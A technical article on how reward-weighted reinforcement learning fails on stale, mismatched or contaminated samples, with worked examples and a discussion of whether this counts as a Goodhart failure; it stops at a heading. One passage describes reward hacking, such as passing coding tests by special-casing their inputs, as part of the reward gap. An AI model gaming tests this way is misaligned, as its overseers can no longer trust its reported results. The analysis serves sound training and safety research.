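# How reward-weighted training fails on data full of bad samples, and what gating, clipping and filtering do about it

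## Reward-weighted updates and contaminated data

Reinforcement learning trains a system on scores instead of example answers. The system produces an output, a checking procedure gives it a numerical reward, and the training algorithm makes outputs with high rewards more likely. Developers of large language models use it after the initial training on text, especially for tasks where a program can check the result, such as maths problems with known answers or code that has to pass tests. Many of the algorithms share a step called a reward-weighted update, which raises or lowers the log-probability of a sampled output by an amount determined by its reward.

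In the textbook case, a reward-weighted update trains a system only on outputs it has just produced. In practice, some of the outputs come from an older version of the system, a different program running the same weights, a broken pipeline or an archive. If these outside samples are mostly bad, they can push the system away from its objective even when every reward is correct.

### A worked example

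Suppose a language model is asked "What is 17 × 6?" and gives only three answers: 102, which is right, with probability 0.6; 112 with probability 0.3; and 92 with probability 0.1. These probabilities are the model's policy. The policy being trained is called the learner, written π. A checker gives a reward R of 1 to 102 and 0 to any other answer, so the expected reward J, which training should raise, is 0.6. This checker never makes mistakes. Real checkers sometimes give a good reward to a bad output (a false positive), which is a separate problem.

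The log-probability gradient, ∇log π(a), is the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of answer a fastest. A real model has billions of parameters, and the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), so a step along the gradient acts on every token in the answer. The toy model has only three parameters, one score per answer, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Its gradient is a vector with 1 for the sampled answer and 0 for the others, minus the policy's probabilities. For the answer 112, this gives −0.6, +0.7 and −0.1 for the scores of 102, 112 and 92. A step in that direction makes 112 more likely by raising its score and lowering the other two.

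Most algorithms subtract a reference value, the baseline, from the reward and weight the update by the difference, called the advantage. With a baseline of 0.6, the correct answer, 102, has an advantage of +0.4 and each wrong answer has −0.6. The algorithm makes a sampled answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and an update of the second kind is called a negative update. Without the baseline, each wrong answer in this example would have weight zero and the algorithm would ignore it.

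### Three update rules

Reward-weighted regression comes from robotics. Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, wanted a method that a physical robot could use while it moved, where trying out random policies is infeasible. The rule is ordinary supervised learning with unequal weights. It fits the new policy to the sampled actions by maximum likelihood and counts each action in proportion to its reward:

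maximise Σᵢ R(aᵢ) log π(aᵢ)

The weights must be non-negative, which any bounded reward can satisfy after a shift, so the rule contains no negative updates. An output loses probability only because others gain more. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (2021) analyses the ideal case, in which the policy draws its own samples. An action's new probability is then its old probability times its expected return, divided by a normalising constant. Suppose the checker in the example gave 0.2 to a wrong but well-formed number. One round would change the three probabilities from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to about 0.88, 0.09 and 0.03. In a companion paper, Peters and Schaal (2007) stress that the method learns smoothly, without dangerous jumps between solutions. Fine-tuning a language model only on its correct answers is the same rule with weights of 1 and 0.

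REINFORCE is older. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a class of simple rules adjusts the weights of a network along the gradient of expected reward. For a single sampled answer the change in the parameters θ is

Δθ ∝ (R(a) − b) ∇log π(a)

where b is the baseline. A good answer pulls the policy towards itself and a bad one pushes it away, with a force proportional to the advantage. Reward-weighted regression refits the policy to a whole weighted sample, while REINFORCE takes one small step and then wants new samples.

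GRPO, short for group-relative policy optimization, keeps the REINFORCE direction and computes the baseline from the data. The learner answers the same question n times, and each answer's advantage is its distance from the group's mean reward in units of the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

If all n answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also describes the opposite extreme, where a single right answer among n gets an advantage of √(n−1) and each wrong answer gets −1/√(n−1). In a group of eight, these are +2.65 and −0.38, so one lucky answer can dominate the group's update. In *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a large language model for coding and agent work, the objective for reasoning problems also divides by the standard deviation,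 but the one for agent tasks only subtracts the mean.

### Where the proof needs the learner's own samples

The REINFORCE update is unbiased: averaged over the learner's own answers, it equals the true gradient of expected reward. The proof takes two lines.

∇J = Σₐ R(a) ∇π(a) = Σₐ π(a) R(a) ∇log π(a)

= the average of R(a) ∇log π(a) over answers a drawn from π

The top line follows from ∇π = π ∇log π. In the bottom line, we interpret the weights π(a) as the rates at which the answers appear in the data. The baseline doesn't change the average gradient, because the average of ∇log π(a) under π is the gradient of the sum of all probabilities, which is always 1 and so has zero gradient.

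When the answers come from a different sampling distribution μ, the calculus still holds, but answer a now appears at the rate μ(a) instead of π(a). The average update becomes Σₐ μ(a) R(a) ∇log π(a). As Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, this is the gradient of a different objective, even if every R(a) is accurate. That objective is the average of the learner's log-probabilities on answers from μ, weighted by reward.

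The choice of baseline also matters when samples come from μ. The average of ∇log π(a) is no longer zero under μ, so adding a constant to all rewards changes the policy update. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) treats this effect separately and calls it drift. Drift pulls the learner towards the sampler where the average advantage is positive and away from it where the average is negative, regardless of how good the individual answers were.

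### The contamination model

A convenient way to describe such data is as a mixture. Osband (2026), in *Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction*, writes

μ = (1 − ρ)π + ρν

Here ρ is the contamination rate, the share of samples that come from another source, and ν is the distribution of that source. Suppose half the batch for the multiplication question comes from a broken generator that always answers 92. Then ρ is 0.5, and the answers 102, 112 and 92 have frequencies 0.3, 0.15 and 0.55. The table gives the resulting average REINFORCE updates to the three scores, with the baseline held at 0.6.

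| Answer | π | μ | Importance ratio π/μ | Surprisal −log π | Average update, samples from π | Average update, samples from μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 102 (right) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2.00 | 0.51 | +0.24 | +0.30 |
| 112 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 2.00 | 1.20 | −0.18 | 0.00 |
| 92 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 2.30 | −0.06 | −0.30 |

The contaminated update still raises the expected reward, so contamination need not reverse learning. But the pressure against 112, the learner's usual mistake, has vanished, while the pressure against 92, an answer the learner seldom gives, has grown fivefold. The two update directions are about 46 degrees apart. A group-mean baseline would fall from 0.6 to 0.3 on average as the data gets worse, and would recover only a quarter of the lost pressure against 112.

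Two quantities from the table, the importance ratio and the surprisal, appear in almost every remedy. The importance ratio, π(a)/μ(a), is the learner's probability of an output divided by the sampler's. Multiplying each update by this ratio gives the true gradient on average. Clipping either caps the ratio or sets the gradient to zero once the ratio leaves a set range. The surprisal, −log π(a), is large when the learner finds an output unlikely. It can be computed without μ, which is useful because the sampler's probabilities are often missing or wrong. Gating multiplies each sample's update by a factor, usually between 0 and 1, that depends on properties of the sample such as surprisal and advantage. Filtering removes samples or whole prompts before the update.

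Any sampling distribution μ fits the mixture formula if ρ is 1 and ν equals μ, so a contamination rate means little without a description of the source. Good samples, such as expert solutions, can also be contamination in this sense. Problems arise when ν consists mainly of failures, especially ones the learner itself would rarely produce.

### Where outside samples come from

Logged datasets are the clearest case. They contain outputs collected earlier from people or other models, and often nobody recorded how likely the source was to produce each one, so ρ is 1 from the start.

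Generating long answers takes a lot of compute, so engineers commonly split one batch into several updates or go over it more than once. The samples match the current policy until the first update, but any samples used after that come from an earlier version of the policy. Pu and colleagues avoid this by taking a single update from each whole batch, which requires generating fresh answers every time.

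Faulty generators produce outputs that no version of the learner would have chosen, such as the truncated generations and corrupted files that Osband mentions. *GLM-5* describes a subtler fault. If the generating software returns finished text and the trainer splits it into tokens again, the boundaries can shift, and the trainer then updates on tokens that the model never sampled. To prevent this, the GLM-5 system now passes the original tokens to the trainer. Some of its test environments also crashed for reasons unrelated to the model, so a sample could count as a failure whatever the model had written.

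Stale actors are workers that generate answers with outdated weights, and their output is stale data. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) distinguishes staleness from replay. A batch is fresh if no update has used any of it before, but it can still contain answers from several older versions of the learner. Large training runs use stale data because it is faster. Reflection AI trained its model Beam for four weeks on about 10,500 GPUs. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the median rollout (one complete attempt at a task, with all its tool calls) took about 12 minutes, but roughly 2% took more than an hour, and about one in five training steps included at least one rollout that had run for over six hours. Waiting for the slowest rollouts would have left hardware idle, so the workers kept generating while the trainer updated the model, and they loaded new weights in the middle of an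 answer. On average, the sampled tokens were five policy versions behind the trainer.

*GLM-5* describes a similar arrangement and reports a "severe off-policy issue", meaning that the model learns from data its current version did not produce. One answer can span several versions of the model, and recomputing its exact probabilities would require storing a long history of checkpoints, which the paper describes as infeasible. Training instead uses the probabilities that the generating software logged at the time.

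Software mismatch remains even when the data is fresh. Training systems generate answers with an inference engine, which is built for speed, and compute gradients with a separate training engine. Both load the same weights, but *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that they add numbers in different orders and at different precision. In finite-precision arithmetic, the order of addition affects the result. Gholipour (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, concludes that even a fully synchronous pipeline can produce slightly off-policy data.

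The discrepancy between the two engines is usually tiny, but not for every token. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) examines a sentence beginning "The problem states that", generated by an eight-billion-parameter model. After "The problem states", the most likely next token was "that" in the inference engine, but in the training engine, with the same weights, it was a colon and a line break, with probability 0.56. For the most extreme tokens in a batch, the two log-probabilities can differ by about 1, which is a factor of 2.7 in probability.

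The Beam measurements allow a rough comparison of mismatch and staleness. The Reflection team tracked the KL divergence between sampler and learner, which measures the gap between two distributions and is zero when they agree. Right after a restart, when both used current weights, it was 0.000087 nats per token. During normal asynchronous running, the median was 0.00022. So even without staleness, and despite several precautions against numerical differences, the gap was about two-fifths of its usual size. These tiny per-token gaps add up over an answer. At the median rate, a 10,000-token answer would accumulate 2.2 nats, which means that the sampler typically gives its own answers about nine times the probability that the learner gives them. Beam's training still remained stable and its benchmark scores kept rising, so training can tolerate this level of contamination with care.

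Small discrepancies between the inference engine's probabilities and the trainer's can be enough to ruin a run. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* compares a standard inference engine with one built to reproduce the trainer's probabilities bit for bit, using plain REINFORCE and keeping everything else equal. On a 30-billion-parameter model, training reward with the standard engine fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280, while with the matched engine it reached 0.753.

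Li and colleagues tested staleness and software mismatch separately on a much smaller model, which they trained on an arithmetic puzzle for 40 steps using the plain policy gradient with no correction. With samples from the current policy, the model reached 46.5% accuracy on unseen puzzles. Accuracy fell to 26.4% with a low-precision sampler, which exaggerates the numerical mismatch, and to 0.2% with a stale sampler that kept the initial weights throughout. The stale sampler left the model worse than before training, when it scored 8.2%, although that delay is extreme for so short a run.

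## In what sense this is a Goodhart failure

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once policymakers rely on them for control. Goodhart's law is now better known in a shorter form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In reinforcement learning the measure is usually the reward, which stands in for what people want, and the law explains why training on a flawed reward goes wrong. Contaminated data can do damage even when every reward is correct, so calling that damage a Goodhart failure requires an argument.

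### The law and its variants

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a Goodhart effect as optimisation destroying the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. It describes four variants, which Garrabrant's earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy* illustrates using height and basketball.

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus a random error, so picking the highest proxy values also picks large errors. A scout who recruits by height alone, for example, gets tall players but not the best ones. This happens whenever the proxy and goal differ at all. It is the mildest variant because a higher proxy value still means a better result on average.

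In extremal Goodhart, optimisation reaches cases unlike those where the proxy tracked the goal. For example, taller people tend to be better at basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant include in this category cases where the proxy tracks the goal up to some boundary and relates to it differently beyond that. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation.

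Causal Goodhart means acting on a correlation without affecting the goal, like taking up basketball to grow taller. In the adversarial variant, someone else games the proxy, as when aspiring players lie about their height.

### Three quantities

To apply this to contaminated data, we have to separate three quantities that coincide in the textbook case. Two of them are U(a), the actual value of an output a to the people who run the training, and R(a), the reward the checker records for it.

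V(π) = Σₐ π(a) U(a)

J(π) = Σₐ π(a) R(a)

S(π) = Σₐ μ(a) (R(a) − b) log π(a)

V is the intended objective and J is the learner's expected recorded reward. S is the surrogate, the function that the update climbs on the sampled data with μ and the baseline b held fixed. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) also uses the term "surrogate".

Errors in the reward make J differ from V, and this difference is the reward gap. In the multiplication example, a checker that compared only the last digit would accept 102, 112 and 92. J would then be 1 for every policy, while the current learner's V would still be 0.6.

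Contamination separates J from S, which we can call the sampling gap. When the samples come from the learner, S and J have the same gradient at the current policy. With the broken generator from the earlier example supplying half the batch, the surrogate becomes

S(π) = 0.12 log π(102) − 0.09 log π(112) − 0.33 log π(92)

and its ranking of policies can differ from J's, as three possible learners illustrate.

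| π(102), π(112), π(92) | Expected reward J | Surrogate S |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 (current) | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.98 | 1.93 |
| 0.10, 0.899, 0.001 | 0.10 | 2.01 |

The surrogate is higher for a learner that is right 10% of the time than for one that is right 98% of the time, even though the checker made no grading errors. So many of the samples in the batch are 92 that making 92 extremely rare raises the surrogate more than answering correctly does. Small steps from the current policy still lead towards 102, but a learner that already gave 112 a high enough probability would move further towards 112 on the same data.

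### The geometry of a wrong reward

The best-developed account of Goodhart's law in reinforcement learning deals with the reward gap. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) represents each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies fill a polytope, a shape with flat sides. Any reward function is linear on this polytope, so it increases fastest in one fixed direction, and there is an angle between the directions of the true reward and a proxy reward.

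With one question and three answers, the shape is a triangle whose corners are "always 102", "always 112" and "always 92". Suppose a faulty checker gives 0.9 to the correct answer, 102, but 1 to 112 and 0 to 92, and the learner starts by giving each answer a third of the time. The proxy reward rises fastest when the learner replaces 92 with a mix of the other two answers. This also improves the true objective, the share of correct answers, which rises from 33% to 47%. Once 92 is gone, the path has reached a side of the triangle. The learner can then gain more proxy reward only by moving along that side, replacing 102 with 112, until the share of correct answers falls to zero.

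Karwowski and colleagues tested this account in small simulated environments, such as grid worlds, with randomly drawn pairs of true and proxy rewards. In 19.3% of the experiments, optimising the proxy first raised the true reward and then lowered it. They also derived a stopping rule for trainers who can bound the angle between the two rewards. The rule prevented every drop but lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

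This analysis does not address the sampling gap, because both of its rewards are expected returns of the learner's own policy, and its experiments compute policies directly from a known environment instead of from logged samples. If the proxy is correct, it points in the same direction as the true reward, and increasing it can never do harm. The rewards in the analysis are also linear functions on a polytope, which always have a maximum at some corner, whereas the surrogate S can grow without limit as the probability of a punished answer approaches zero.

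### The argument for the name

Manheim and Garrabrant's definition requires a goal, a proxy that tracks it, and optimisation that stops the proxy from tracking it. Here the goal is J, which is as good as V when the rewards are correct.

The surrogate is a plausible proxy for J. The trainer follows it because estimating J directly requires fresh answers for each new policy. In Manheim and Garrabrant's set-up, the decision-maker can't act on the goal directly, whereas a trainer could by collecting those answers. But they also count measures chosen for their simplicity as proxies, and a surrogate computed from old data is one.

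It also tracks the goal at first, because the two gradients agree on a fresh batch. This agreement is only local, and every update moves the learner away from the point where they agree.

The premise that optimisation breaks the connection needs the most care. Le Roux and colleagues point out that when a learner trains on its own samples, an answer that has become rare seldom appears in the data, so the pressure against it fades. An old batch, however, contains the same bad answers at the same frequency no matter how unlikely the learner has become to produce them, and the surrogate keeps increasing as their probability falls. When they trained an eight-billion-parameter language model on grade-school maths problems in this way, its test accuracy dropped substantially as the updates took it further from the data. This matches extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation moves the system out of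 the region where a relationship holds.

A broken generator is a weaker match for Goodhart's law. Its samples are wrong for the learner before the first update, so optimisation doesn't create the gap, though it can widen it. In the example, the generator accounts for 71% of the failures in the batch at the start. If the learner improved until it was right 98% of the time, the generator would account for 98% of the failures.

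Some readers want a stricter test than Manheim and Garrabrant's. In a comment on the blog post that accompanied the Karwowski paper, also titled *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, John Wentworth objected that Goodhart's law is about failures of generalisation, not of approximation. If a proxy is within ε of the goal everywhere, optimising it gives a result at most 2ε worse than the best possible, so in serious cases the proxy must stop resembling the goal at all. The sampling gap meets this test fairly well, since the surrogate is accurate near the sampling policy and can be arbitrarily wrong far from it.

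*Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* (Ashton, 2020) is also a loose precedent for using the name when rewards are correct. It describes a simulated dog that wants to go out without a coat in sunshine. The dog can read a barometer, which helps predict the weather, and can press a button that sets the reading to high without changing the weather. When the dog could not see the air pressure itself, an off-policy algorithm that learned from stored experience ended up pressing the button in all ten runs, with an average reward of 2.05. An on-policy algorithm found the best strategy in all ten and averaged 4.15. Ashton hypothesizes that the off-policy algorithm failed because its stored experience mixed natural high readings with ones the dog had produced. However, the two algorithms also differ in other ways, and the proxy here is the barometer, not the surrogate.

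### The objection that this is ordinary off-policy bias

A statistician could reply that the rewards are measured correctly but the samples come from the wrong distribution, a problem that already has a name. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) analyse it this way in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*. They assume true rewards and check whether the average update is zero when the learner already has the optimal policy, which is a minimal requirement.

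They prove that a broad class of updates can meet this requirement in only two ways. One is to weight each complete output in proportion to its importance ratio. The other is to use a KL penalty, which deducts reward as the learner moves away from a reference policy. At the optimum of this penalised objective, reward minus penalty is the same number for every output. If the baseline equals that number, every advantage is zero, whichever policy produced the samples. Other combinations can change even an optimal learner, though not necessarily for the worse. In the multiplication example, when a learner always answers 102, the update changes its three scores by +0.42, −0.09 and −0.33, which only pushes it further towards 102.

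The objection is correct about the mathematics. We can state everything about the sampling gap without mentioning Goodhart, and Osband uses another name, "negative learning from surprising data". Using "Goodhart" here also risks stretching the word to cover everything. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that any natural definition of Goodhart that includes the regressional variant is already very broad.

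Off-policy bias is the difference between a single update's average direction and the true gradient. Calling the sampling gap a Goodhart failure adds a prediction about many updates, that increasing the surrogate will help at first and harm later. This prediction gives the trainer a reason to limit the number of updates per batch and to judge progress by the reward on fresh outputs instead of by the surrogate. The label is still an interpretation, and it fits some kinds of contamination better than others.

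### Four cases

The clearest example is training on stale data with correct rewards. Osband trained a small network to classify handwritten digits, with a reward of 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one. The network learned from labels chosen by a copy of itself from 1,000 updates earlier. With plain REINFORCE, the error rate stayed at 90%, the rate expected from random guessing. Multiplying each update by the exact importance ratio reduced the error to about 8% after 10,000 updates. This correction did not change the rewards, so the sampling must have caused the failure. The learner's own updates had moved it away from the policy that produced the data, as the Goodhart reading requires.

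A verifier that accepts a wrong proof causes an ordinary Goodhart failure. If the learner wrote the proof, the data is clean and the update increases J, but J rewards a worthless proof. Importance ratios would not help, because they only recover the gradient of J. If the proof came from an old batch, the update would also depart from that gradient. The harm from verifier errors depends partly on how often very large ones occur.

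A learner can also discover an exploit by itself, such as passing a coding test by special-casing the test's inputs. This is called reward hacking or reward gaming, and it is also part of the reward gap. Karwowski and colleagues use "Goodharting" only for reward gaming in which optimising the proxy helps before it harms, so an exploit that is useless from the outset wouldn't qualify. Reward hacking requires the learner to produce the exploit and collect a reward for it, whereas contamination can damage a learner that has never found a flaw in the checker, through outputs it would never have written.

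The recorded reward on fresh outputs helps distinguish reward hacking from harm caused by contamination. During reward hacking, the recorded reward keeps rising while the real quality of the outputs falls. When contamination harms a learner whose rewards are correct, both fall, even if the surrogate is still rising.

Small-batch noise from clean data isn't a Goodhart failure. Osband (2026), in *Delightful Policy Gradient*, analyses a single question with one right answer, where the learner produces its own samples. In that setting the update is unbiased, so there is no systematic gap for optimisation to widen, and the random errors of individual batches matter less as the batches grow. If the trainer keeps updating on the same small batch, however, a systematic gap does develop, because the learner fits that batch's random errors. *Goodhart Taxonomy* classes many cases of overfitting as extremal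 Goodhart, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also treat overfitting as an instance of the law.

Contaminated data can also cause this kind of noise. Osband notes that, for a single question and a learner close to the optimum, pushing down a wrong answer still moves the learner partly in the right direction, even if the answer came from an outside source. The harm comes from large sideways components of the updates that don't cancel in a finite batch. By the definition used here, this is noise rather than a Goodhart failure.

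## When every reward is positive: imitating the mediocre majority

Reward-weighted regression copies every output in the data, giving more weight to those with higher rewards. It is stable because it has no negative updates. A sum of log-probabilities with non-negative weights has a maximum, whereas the surrogate in the multiplication example could grow without limit. But the policy at that maximum may be worse than the starting policy. If poor outputs earn some reward and greatly outnumber the good ones, the learner mostly copies poor outputs.

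### The policy that fits the data best

For a single question, the update looks for the policy π that maximises

Σₐ μ(a) r(a) log π(a)

where no reward r(a) is negative and the probabilities π(a) sum to 1. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another must gain nothing, so μ(a)r(a)/π(a) has to be the same number for every answer. The best-fitting policy is therefore proportional to μ(a)r(a):

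π′(a) = μ(a) r(a) / E_μ[r]

Here E_μ[r] is the average reward in the data. The new policy's expected reward is

J(π′) = Σₐ π′(a) r(a) = E_μ[r²] / E_μ[r] = E_μ[r] + Var_μ[r] / E_μ[r]

A variance is never negative, so π′ is at least as good as the sampler, and strictly better unless all the sampled answers earn the same reward. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* proves the same improvement for tasks with many steps, where an action's expected return replaces r(a). In that proof the learner generates its own data, so improving on the sampler means improving on the learner's previous policy. With outside data, π′ is guaranteed to match or beat only the sampler, not the learner's current policy, whose probabilities don't appear in the formula for π′.

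Suppose good answers earn a reward of 1, poor ones earn 0.4 as partial credit, and every reward is correct. The learner gives a good answer half the time, but the trainer then fits it to data in which only 10% of the answers are good. A contamination rate of 0.8 would produce such data if the outside source gave only poor answers.

| Policy | Share of good answers | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
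| Learner before training | 50% | 0.70 |
| Sampler | 10% | 0.46 |
| Learner after training | 22% | 0.53 |

The update has improved on the sampler, as the formula says it must, and has made the learner much worse.

*On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that reward-weighted regression is equivalent to success conditioning, which imitates the actions taken in successful attempts. We can therefore also explain the result by treating the reward as a chance of success, so that a poor answer succeeds 40% of the time. Among 1,000 samples, all 100 good answers succeed, and so do 360 of the 900 poor ones. A learner that imitates these 460 successes will give a good answer 22% of the time.

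Taking smaller steps doesn't avoid the problem. In the multiplication example, small steps on contaminated data still raised the expected reward, but here the gradient for the good answer's score is 0.10 − 0.46 × 0.5 = −0.13, so good answers become less likely from the first step.

### Repeated updates

When the learner generates fresh data for every round, each update multiplies the odds of a good answer by 1/0.4, or 2.5. The share of good answers rises from 50% to 71%, then 86%, then 94%. On a fixed dataset, every refit gives the same 22% share. The convergence theorem assumes fresh data each round, strictly positive rewards, and an initial policy that gives every action some probability.

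Between these extremes, the learner may generate part of each batch while a faulty source keeps supplying the rest. If that source gives only poor answers, at a contamination rate of ρ, the share of good answers settles at

(0.6 − ρ) / (0.6 (1 − ρ))

At 20% contamination, the learner levels off at 83% good answers. At 50%, it levels off at 33%, so a learner that starts with 50% good answers gets steadily worse. At 60% or more, good answers disappear altogether, because poor samples arrive too fast for the higher reward on good ones to offset them.

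### Subtracting the lowest reward

Every answer in the example earns at least 0.4, and good answers earn another 0.6. The 0.4 is the same for every answer, so it only trains the learner to copy the sampler. It makes up 87% of the average reward (0.40 of 0.46), so the refitted policy is a mixture of 87% sampler and 13% good answers. Li and colleagues describe this drift.

Subtracting 0.4 from every reward removes that part. The rewards become 0.6 for good answers and 0 for bad ones, so the refitted policy gives only good answers. The subtraction lowers every policy's expected reward by the same amount, so it doesn't change which policy is best. It works at any contamination rate as long as the data contains some good answers.

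Adding a constant has the opposite effect. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* notes that making rewards positive with a linear transformation requires a known lower bound on them. If the trainer picks a very cautious bound and adds 10 to every reward in the example, the weights become 11 and 10.4. These are so close that the learner almost entirely imitates the sampler, giving a good answer 10.5% of the time.

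Accurate rewards of 0 for bad answers and 1 for good ones avoid this problem. Bad samples then have no weight, so a batch of 1,000 samples with 100 good answers trains the learner exactly as those 100 would alone. The bad samples only waste the computation used to generate them, provided none passes the check by mistake. Fine-tuning only on correct answers is equivalent to using these rewards, and a question with no correct samples contributes nothing to training.

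Le Roux and colleagues point out that the baseline generally has to be as low as the lowest reward to guarantee that the ordinary REINFORCE update is stable on outside data. The worst samples then drop out of the objective, so the learner can't learn from them.

### Exponential weights

Subtracting the same amount from every reward works less well when questions differ in difficulty. If poor answers earn 0.8 on an easy question and 0.2 on a hard one, subtracting 0.2 from both still leaves poor answers to the easy question with a reward of 0.6. Subtracting each question's average reward would adjust for difficulty, but it would produce negative weights, which the regression can't use.

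Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, subtract the average and then exponentiate, which makes all the weights positive again. A sample with return R from situation s gets the weight

w = exp((R − V(s)) / β)

where V(s) is the estimated average return from s and β is a constant called the temperature. The weights come from a constrained optimisation problem. Peng and colleagues look for the policy with the largest expected improvement over the sampler, subject to a limit on its KL divergence from the sampler. The solution is the sampler's policy multiplied by these weights and normalised, with β as the Lagrange multiplier, which is the price of moving further from the data. In practice they fix β in advance and cap the largest weights so that the gradients don't explode.

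For a single question, V(s) scales all the weights equally, so it cancels. Only differences between rewards matter, so adding a constant to every reward has no effect. In the running example, a good answer gets exp(0.6/β) times the weight of a poor one. The table shows how the temperature β affects the fit when 10% of the answers in the data are good. Its last column is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted samples that would give a similarly precise average.

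| Temperature β | Share of good answers after fitting | Expected reward | Effective samples per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 0.50 | 951 |
| 0.5 | 27% | 0.56 | 758 |
| 0.2 | 69% | 0.81 | 205 |
| 0.1 | 98% | 0.99 | 105 |

Exponential weights don't fix the problem by themselves. At a temperature of β = 1, the result is worse than with the plain rewards, and the learner only improves on its original 50% once β is below about 0.27. Lowering β lets the learner move further from a bad sampler but makes it rely on fewer samples. With two reward levels, the effective number of samples can't fall below 100, the number of good answers, but with more varied rewards, a very low β could put nearly all the weight on a few extreme samples.

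Peng and colleagues tested the method on simulated control tasks, where it did far better than reward-weighted regression. Its final return was 3,405 on a one-legged hopping robot and 5,813 on a two-legged walker, compared with 605 and 406 for reward-weighted regression. The exponential can't explain this gap, because they write the older method with exponentiated returns too. Among other differences, the new method subtracts V(s) and reuses old data, and these two components mattered most when they removed components one at a time.

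The reused data came from a buffer of the 50,000 most recent samples. Each round added about 2,000, so about 96% of the buffer was stale at any time. Training remained stable even with a buffer of 500,000, although progress could be slower. That is to be expected if the KL limit keeps the learner close to the policies in the buffer. However, the stale data came from earlier versions of an improving learner, and the buffer kept discarding the oldest samples. Policies trained on fixed datasets also matched or beat the ones that had produced the data, but that data came from trained policies, so the test doesn't show what happens when most of the data is bad.

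### Logged data with few successes

Offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed log without collecting new data, is a more direct test. Its algorithms estimate how good each action is, but the estimates are unreliable for actions missing from the log, so most algorithms include a term that keeps the learner close to the logged actions. If that term weights all logged actions equally and the log is full of failures, it keeps the learner close to failing behaviour.

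In *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting*, Hong, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) built 32 datasets to measure this effect. They used four simulated robots from D4RL, a standard benchmark for offline learning. In each dataset, 1%, 5%, 10% or 50% of the data came from either an expert policy or a medium policy that performed a third as well. The rest came from a policy that acted at random.

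Their remedy changes how often the algorithm samples each trajectory, a complete attempt at the task. They rescale the returns so that the worst trajectory in the dataset scores 0 and the best scores 1, then sample each trajectory in proportion to exp(return/α). They set the temperature α to 0.1 or 0.2, depending on the algorithm, which makes the best trajectory about 22,000 or 150 times as likely to be sampled as the worst, respectively. A second version first adjusts each return by subtracting the return expected from that trajectory's starting state. Both versions can be added to an existing algorithm with almost no extra computation.

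The effect is easiest to see in behaviour cloning, which imitates the sampled actions. For each share of good data, the table averages the published scores over the eight datasets. A score of 0 matches the random policy and 1 matches the expert, though half of the datasets contain no expert data.

| Share of expert or medium data | Uniform sampling | Best 10% of trajectories only | Weighted by return | Weighted by return minus expected return |
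|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

With 5% good data, reweighting raises the average score from 0.10 to nearly 0.7. With 1%, it helps much less, perhaps because there are too few good trajectories to learn from. Keeping only the best 10% is much less reliable, and Hong and colleagues suggest the right cut-off may depend on the dataset.

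Even when half the data comes from an expert, uniform sampling scores only 0.04 for the hopper and 0.01 for the walker, compared with 0.80 for a running robot whose attempts continue after a fall. This is probably because attempts with the hopper and walker end when the robot falls, so a learner that copies random actions half the time soon fails. In the single-question example, a learner that was good half the time still collected half of the available successes, but copying a poor majority over many steps can reduce success much more.

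Reweighting also helped CQL, IQL and TD3+BC, three offline algorithms that learn value estimates as well as imitating. On the mixed datasets, a randomly chosen run with reweighting had more than a 70% chance of beating one with uniform sampling. On 30 regular benchmark datasets, where good trajectories are more common, the chance was about 50%, so reweighting neither helped nor hurt overall.

The gains were larger in datasets with more positive-sided variance, which measures how far the better trajectories rise above the mean. This agrees with the formula for J(π′), in which improvement over the sampler is proportional to reward variance. If every trajectory is about equally bad, no choice of positive weights can make the data good to imitate.

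### Lucky outcomes

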